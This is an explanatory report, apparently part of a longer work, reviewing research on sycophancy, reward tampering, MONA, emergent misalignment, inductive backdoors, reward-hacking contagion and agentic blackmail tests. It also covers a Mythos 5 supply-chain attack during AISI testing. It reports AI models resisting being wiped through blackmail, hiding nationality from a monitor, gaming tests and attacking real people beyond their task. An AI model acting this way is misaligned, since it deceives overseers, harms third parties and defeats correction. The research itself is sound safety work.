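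A paper in *Nature* in April 2026 reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (cited in *Pander Score*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI (cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, 2026). If users who depend on an assistant also rate it highly, their ratings will not correct the problem.

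### Asking about an action that the agent did not take

Some agents could go further than flattery and interfere with the feedback itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that gradually changes its user's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Their remedy, *decoupled approval*, changes which action the overseer rates:

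1. The agent looks at the current situation and draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. It asks the overseer to rate the other.
4. Training uses the rating to make the action it asked about more or less likely, and leaves the action it carried out alone.

Suppose the email assistant can either do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or send the manager a gift, which deserves 0. After a gift, the manager is in a good mood and adds 10 points to whatever they rate next. The assistant currently chooses each action half the time.

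| | Average rating for working | Average rating for the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval: rate the action carried out | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Decoupled approval: rate the other action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Training on ordinary approval favours gifts, but with decoupled approval the manager's good mood raises both actions' ratings equally, so working keeps its true lead of one point. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

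In one experiment, agents had to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. They received feedback through blocks there and could change their own scores by pushing the blocks. An agent seeking ordinary reward tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. When a network was added to detect and penalise tampering, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

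Agents that learned from approval one action at a time tampered much less often, even without decoupling. They tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, mostly when a block happened to be on their path. Decoupling reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. An agent that received its true reward directly, and so gained nothing from tampering, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

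The overseer in this experiment was a network that was already very good at the task, whereas a real person would have to rate actions without seeing how they turn out. The proof also fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising. Decoupling does not protect against a reply that misleads the manager as they read it, because the manager will overrate it whether or not the assistant has sent it.

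### Training on an overseer's forecast

MONA, the method that takes an agent's foresight from an overseer, is a remedy for cheats that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus everything that follows:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

r₁ + (how useful the overseer expects this step to be)

The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the step led to. An action that sets up a cheat three steps later therefore gets rewarded only if the overseer likes it for some other reason. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the cheat.

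Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which the right output was always the same, and earned high scores with code that did badly on proper tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the proper tests.

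In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model rarely triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than would have been possible without information about nationality. It had learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's small loan and stable job favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it described the same finances sceptically. The MONA model scored about as well as any model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

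The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box and stopped. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts very inaccurate, the MONA agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but it could do so without learning to block the camera.

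The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading each summary. Hidden information about nationality returned to the summaries, even though this method seems to give a more accurate forecast, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model.

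A drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn a strategy whose value its overseer can't foresee, however good it is. *MONA* gives the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, and because developers could still detect most cheating, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

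The method does not prevent cheats that fit into one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. Sycophancy also fits into one step, because a flattering reply earns its reward immediately. Developers can make steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, but a single chatbot reply is already a small step.

### Errors that please the judge

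Most of these failures occurred because training exploited errors in the scoring. Flattering replies, invented quotations and trivial tests scored higher than they deserved, so training made them more common. None of this required the model to have a goal of its own, though such training might give it one, and some experiments have found that learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour in other areas.

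They also fit the first step of Christiano's argument reasonably well, because the raters did not knowingly approve anything disastrous, but they fit the second step much less well. Anyone who predicts people accurately knows that they don't want an assistant to manipulate them. An approval-directed agent would act on that prediction, but approval training discourages manipulation only if raters notice it and mark it down.

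Whether people notice an assistant's faults depends on what they can check. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In the story task, the model learned to answer correctly once the reward model had access to the story. The email assistant's manager would spot a rude reply to the lawyer at once, but would give a good rating to a confident letter falsely stating that a court had already dismissed the claim, unless the manager looked up the case.

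## Language models fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad behaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and that the model began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and the work later appeared in *Nature*. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano claimed that when a system mispredicts its user, the failures don't look malignant. The GPT-4o result doesn't fit this claim, though vans that drift off the road and chatbots that flatter people fit it fairly well.

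### The insecure code experiment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained vulnerable code. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not warn of any. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) lists some of the model's later answers to unrelated questions. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

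The usual figure for how often this happened, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate for a question that nobody picked for its results. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

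Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly hostile, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect, even when the code is insecure.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that training on the teaching control data can also cause misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on this data and then put ordinary questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code gave almost none. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

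### What kind of author writes like this

Betley's team suggested that the teaching data was harmless because it could be explained without assuming the author meant harm. A language model learns in pretraining to continue text by many kinds of author. Fine-tuning on insecure code may make it more likely to write like someone who would sabotage a stranger's program, including when it gives opinions on other subjects.

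A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose a model starts with a weight for each of three possible authors and updates the weights as the pessimistic imitator does, multiplying each one by the probability that the author would have written the observed text.

| Author | Starting weight | Chance of leaving a flaw nobody asked for | Weight after five such flaws | Weight after five flaws that users asked for |
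|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 1% | almost 0 | 98.9% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 96% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that all three authors would be equally likely to supply flawed code on request, so the examples don't help identify which one is writing. In the other case, the malicious author is the most likely, because even a careless programmer gets the security right fairly often, so 6,000 flawed examples out of 6,000 look deliberate.

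By the same calculation, diluting the data with sound replies should help. If half the replies are sound, the careless author would produce each pair of one flawed and one sound reply with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the malicious author with probability only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Wang and colleagues varied the share of flawed examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in models trained on code once 75% of it was insecure, and in models trained on answers to health questions once 25% of them were wrong.

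A neural network doesn't keep an explicit list of authors, so evidence for this account has to come from inside the network. Wang's team, at OpenAI, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of components called features. Many features become active on a recognisable kind of text. The search went as follows:

1. Record which of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep 1,000 candidates.
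2. Add each candidate artificially to the original model's activity and see whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the feature from the fine-tuned models and see whether their answers improve.
4. Read the pretraining documents in which the successful features are most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later searched a million web documents for the sources of similar features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

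Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong advice in any of several subjects, including health, law and personal finance, had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. When a user needed money fast, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward is a single number for each answer, which is far less information than a full example to copy, Wang and colleagues suspect that the broad misbehaviour was already represented in the model and easy to bring out.

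The misalignment was also easy to reverse. For GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, training on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so good data from a different subject may have suppressed the broader misalignment more than the original habit of writing insecure code.

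### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but it was much less consistent in open models. They fine-tuned 12 of these on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. When prompted to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

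Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice raised misalignment scores in all 12 models, though partly because medical advice overlaps with questions about harm. Larger models again scored worse. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to expect the problem to go away as models grow.

Developers can often avoid this misalignment by training less. In five of the seven runs where training on insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They could not inspect GPT-4o partway through training, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment.

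Some of the evidence for quick recovery has weakened. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a smaller model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after about 40 examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their model and data differed from those of Wang's team, so this does not overturn the OpenAI result, but it is a good reason to check that result for similar artefacts.

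Researchers also disagree about whether "persona" is the right explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal representation to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions tended to get more hostile answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and hostility. Changing the data's format while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut the effect by about half. When they took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

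These findings are evidence against the idea that any bad data switches on a single evil character. They fit better with a weaker version of the persona account, in which the model learns what sort of author writes in contexts like the training data. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in different ways, such as by deceiving people or producing abuse. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms a model uses to keep its characters distinct. Each account is based on a different combination of models and data, so nobody has yet tested them properly against each other.

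### Broad effects from data that looks harmless

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that training a model on outdated names for birds could make it behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The names are harmless, but they are the kind that someone in the nineteenth century would have used.

Another of their datasets contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asked for an unusual answer format. The researchers mixed these with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on this mixture, behaved normally until someone asked for that format. In that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard test questions.

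A developer who read those 90 answers might not object to any of them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that read like ordinary training material but made models trained on them show a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search found 6,575 of them. Machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects of 64 datasets were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

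Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for such datasets, so the number they found is weak evidence of how often developers train on one by accident. But they cite a case where this happened, in which Anthropic found only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Developers don't usually train models on sabotaged code, but they do use reinforcement learning on programming tasks with imperfect tests. A model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in coding environments also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

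The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced the spread to other misconduct by 75–90%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives one such instruction, which includes the words "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this will help developers understand their training environments. If the persona account is right, the method works because cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character, and the teaching control worked for the same reason.

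Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both findings outside Anthropic. They gave Llama-3.3-70B programming problems with incorrect tests, which honest code could not pass, and hints about how to cheat. Their tests for wider misconduct included two office scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor the model. In the other, one more compliance violation would persuade the board to expand the AI's role, and the model could invent one by a human colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on the combined tests, but those trained with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

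Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model permission to cheat in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. This suggests that how a model describes cheating is a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

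Permission during training has other limits. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission can trigger the bad behaviour. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." The model then called itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time when given that instruction, and almost never without it. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Related experiments showed smaller effects when models trained on their own outputs or on written reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic did.

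### Copying a teammate's cheat

Bad examples in a model's context can also change its behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Vaid told them to report any task they could not complete and not to write code specifically to satisfy the tests. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated only 7% of the time when working alone.

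Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

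Vaid considers whether the record may give agents permission to cheat or show them a method they would not otherwise have used. Both probably contribute. After reading a single sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. These agents had no cheat to copy, so learning a method from the record cannot explain the difference. But permission cannot easily explain why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

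Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold everywhere. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

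None of this behaviour looks malicious. People also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, and an agent that predicts what a member of a rule-breaking team would do next should predict more rule-breaking. But the rule was in the instructions, and the person who wrote it presumably wanted it followed.

### How far the villain can plan

The hostile models were also imitating a human type, though a mostly fictional one. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers gave replies including "World Domination" and "To conquer the digital universe" when asked what they would do if nobody controlled them. A system with a secret plan to seize power would have good reason to answer differently. The replies sound like a film villain's lines, and Wang and colleagues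 similarly describe the toxic persona's style as comically evil.

These results are some comfort to defenders of imitation. The models did not discover an alien goal, and most of the tests only required them to say something nasty in a single reply. If the steps of a ten-step harmful scheme were independent, a model that behaved like a villain 20% of the time would complete all ten about once in ten million attempts. In a real task the steps are not independent, because a model that has begun in character continues from its own earlier words. Vaid's agents, for example, kept cheating within a conversation.

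The blackmail and framing scenarios come closer to planning, because the model has to notice an opportunity and act on it. But the scenarios supply the motive and easy access to the means. They don't show whether a fine-tuned model would pursue a hostile aim unprompted for weeks, through setbacks. A model that can imitate a competent person's planning could presumably use the same skill when imitating a villain, so the lack of long schemes so far may reflect the tests more than any limit on the persona.

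Cohen and Hutter argue that a dangerous imitator would be easy to tell from a human, but that does not guarantee that training will penalise the difference. A real programmer who writes insecure code does not usually want to exterminate humanity, so anyone could tell the fine-tuned GPT-4o from that programmer by asking about something other than code. The fine-tuning data contained only code, so training could not penalise this difference.

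### An archive with a few bad habits

Suppose the manager in the email example is decent except for a habit of leaving a small fee out of price quotations. A developer fine-tunes a language model only on those quotations to make a sales assistant. When the £40,000 legal threat arrives, the manager would still forward it to the firm's lawyer. The assistant might instead reply with a forged receipt, because it has learned from hundreds of examples that it writes on behalf of someone who misleads customers.

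Christiano pictured good-enough behaviours as a crater, in which an AI with a slightly wrong model of the user still ends up in the right place. This assumes that slightly bad data produces a slightly inaccurate model of the user. Emergent misalignment suggests that such data can instead produce an accurate model of a different person. Making the bad examples subtler does not necessarily help, since Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

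The first step of the robustness argument holds only in a narrower form. A model of people in general still predicts that they don't want to die, and GPT-4o surely retained that knowledge when it recommended electrocution. But an imitator acts on its prediction of what one particular author would do, and human writing includes authors who want terrible things. The second step is that people want the system to consult them and not manipulate them. It fails for the same reason, since a system imitating a villain wouldn't ask their permission.

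An approval-directed agent as Christiano first described it might do better, because it would use what it knows about the user's wishes to choose its actions. A model trained on approval is not guaranteed to do this. In the o3-mini experiments, rewarding bad advice was enough to produce the wider misbehaviour, and a rater who keeps approving misleading quotations would be giving a similar reward.

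Developers have to notice misalignment before they can correct it. Open hostility is easy to notice, and a model that praises Nazis when asked about dinner guests is unlikely to get through testing. Misalignment is harder to notice when the bad examples are mixed with ordinary data. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked GPT-4o to put its answers in a Python template, the misalignment rate was 25%. Some misalignment still appeared under that template when only 5% of the data was insecure code. A tester who knew about the insecure code might think to try this, but a developer who had missed the code would have no particular reason to.

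## Safety training tested far from its training data

Training a language model on a few thousand bad examples can make it hostile on subjects the examples don't cover. Developers would like training on good examples to generalize in the same way, because nobody can write an example for every situation an agent will meet.

How far we can expect safety training to carry over depends on how unfamiliar the new situation is. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design is only slightly unfamiliar, and according to the essay, most tests of AI models involve about the same degree of unfamiliarity. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against the light, is much further from the training data. Hoping that a chatbot's good conduct will carry over to running the world also involves a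 large jump from the training data.

### Chat-trained models with a company inbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which language models worked as agents inside fictional companies. In one scenario, the model could read and send company email and was told to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails showed that an employee was about to wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval, and that the employee was having an affair. The model could accept the wipe, object to it, or threaten to expose the affair.

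Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. According to Fortune (2025), the models would normally refuse harmful requests, but sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models when the scenario included both a conflict over the model's goal and a threat to replace the model.

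Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately closed off the ethical options, and that models preferred ethical routes when they had them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no cases of this behavior in real use. A member of its alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. Still, the models had been through safety training, and it often failed in this setting.

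### What ten thousand refusals taught

Anthropic's researchers later used these tests to study which kinds of training carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered two possible reasons why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it might never have covered situations like this, leaving the models to rely on what they had learned in pretraining.

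They favour the second explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would be odd if such training had caused it. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the instructions called it something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would.

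Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models underneath them. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail tests, so their pretraining data could not have included reports of those tests. The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

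Training on scenarios much like the test reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude invent tens of thousands of scenarios with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them.

The researchers got a far better result by changing how the assistant explained its choices. When generating the training examples, they added instructions to think carefully about ethics, openness and human authority, and removed them before training. The assistant made the same choice as before in every example, but spent more of each answer discussing its obligations.

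| Fine-tuning data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests, but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it removes the misbehaviour developers were measuring but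 leaves most of the underlying problem.

### Advice, principles and stories

The last row of the table comes from a very different set of examples, in which users asked the assistant what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round some form of oversight. One user was responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity and wanted to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declined to name a threshold, suggested faster ways to get approval, and said the decision belonged with the grid's operators and possibly its regulators.

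The assistant in these examples never faces a dilemma of its own or takes an action, but training on three million tokens of its advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate as zero, but a later comparison implies about 1%.) The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

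The advice format alone did not produce this result. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less often than with no extra training.

They also taught the constitution more directly. They continued training a pretrained model on invented documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. A large collection of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although it did not target blackmail. The rate was still falling when the collection of documents reached 350 million tokens.

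One set of about 12,000 stories narrated the AI character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

The models that recalled the constitution best also gave better answers to open-ended questions and chose blackmail less often, which is some evidence that they had not simply memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

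### Why reasons might carry further than examples

In the email assistant example, the developers fine-tune the assistant on 10,000 cases in which it comes across a colleague's secret and does nothing with it. The assistant then receives the £40,000 legal threat and finds an old message that would embarrass the lawyer. "Never use a colleague's secret" and "never threaten people to get your way" both fit all 10,000 cases, but only the second rule would stop the assistant from using the message to threaten the lawyer.

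If the answers in those cases also explain that threatening someone is wrong even for a good cause, the model has to predict the explanation as well as the choice. A model that has learned only the rule about colleagues will predict the explanation badly, so training pushes it towards the broader rule. A paragraph of reasons can provide much more information about the underlying rule than a choice between two options, which provides at most one bit.

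Explanations also reveal more about the author. An assistant that silently passes up a chance to blackmail someone may be decent, or may not have noticed the chance. One that explains its objection is much more likely to be decent, and a model that learns to write like this author should behave better in other situations too. This applies the persona account of emergent misalignment to good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on a few of Claude's traits can bring out the rest.

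However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution may change the advice as well as the explanation, for example by making the advice more cautious or more respectful of human authority. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice fixed and vary only the reasons given for it.

Performance on the three tests also improved faster during reinforcement learning when Kutasov and colleagues made the training data more varied. They took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and used more varied instructions. Part of the original problem may therefore simply have been that the model had rarely seen a list of tools during safety training.

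### Disagreement about how far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

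Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Training that rewards a model for solving hard problems could be a much tougher test. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more hopeful results. AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method was tested on the type of failure it was designed to fix, which is closer to the earlier example of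 a new fork with a similar design than to the wooden fork.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one researcher's overall assessment, not the result of one experiment. It is compatible with the earlier finding that some kinds of training carry over to some tests. But Lindsey was writing after Claude and other AI systems had directed attacks at real people and computer systems, and those cases make a confident reading of the earlier results hard to justify.

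### An attack on a real software project

One of these attacks took place in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

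In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which hides harmful code in software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the incident became public, the Institute's researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed this. If the model had sincerely believed it, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

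### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet:

1. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.
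3. They let some copies of the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns.
4. They asked other copies directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, and further clarifications made these answers more reliable. But the clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the next step.

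Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. The instruction worked much better than the facts had, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued an attack even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real.

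Depending on the model, the written reasoning contained explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. In the rest, the models apparently never raised the question of harm, though they could answer it correctly when someone else asked.

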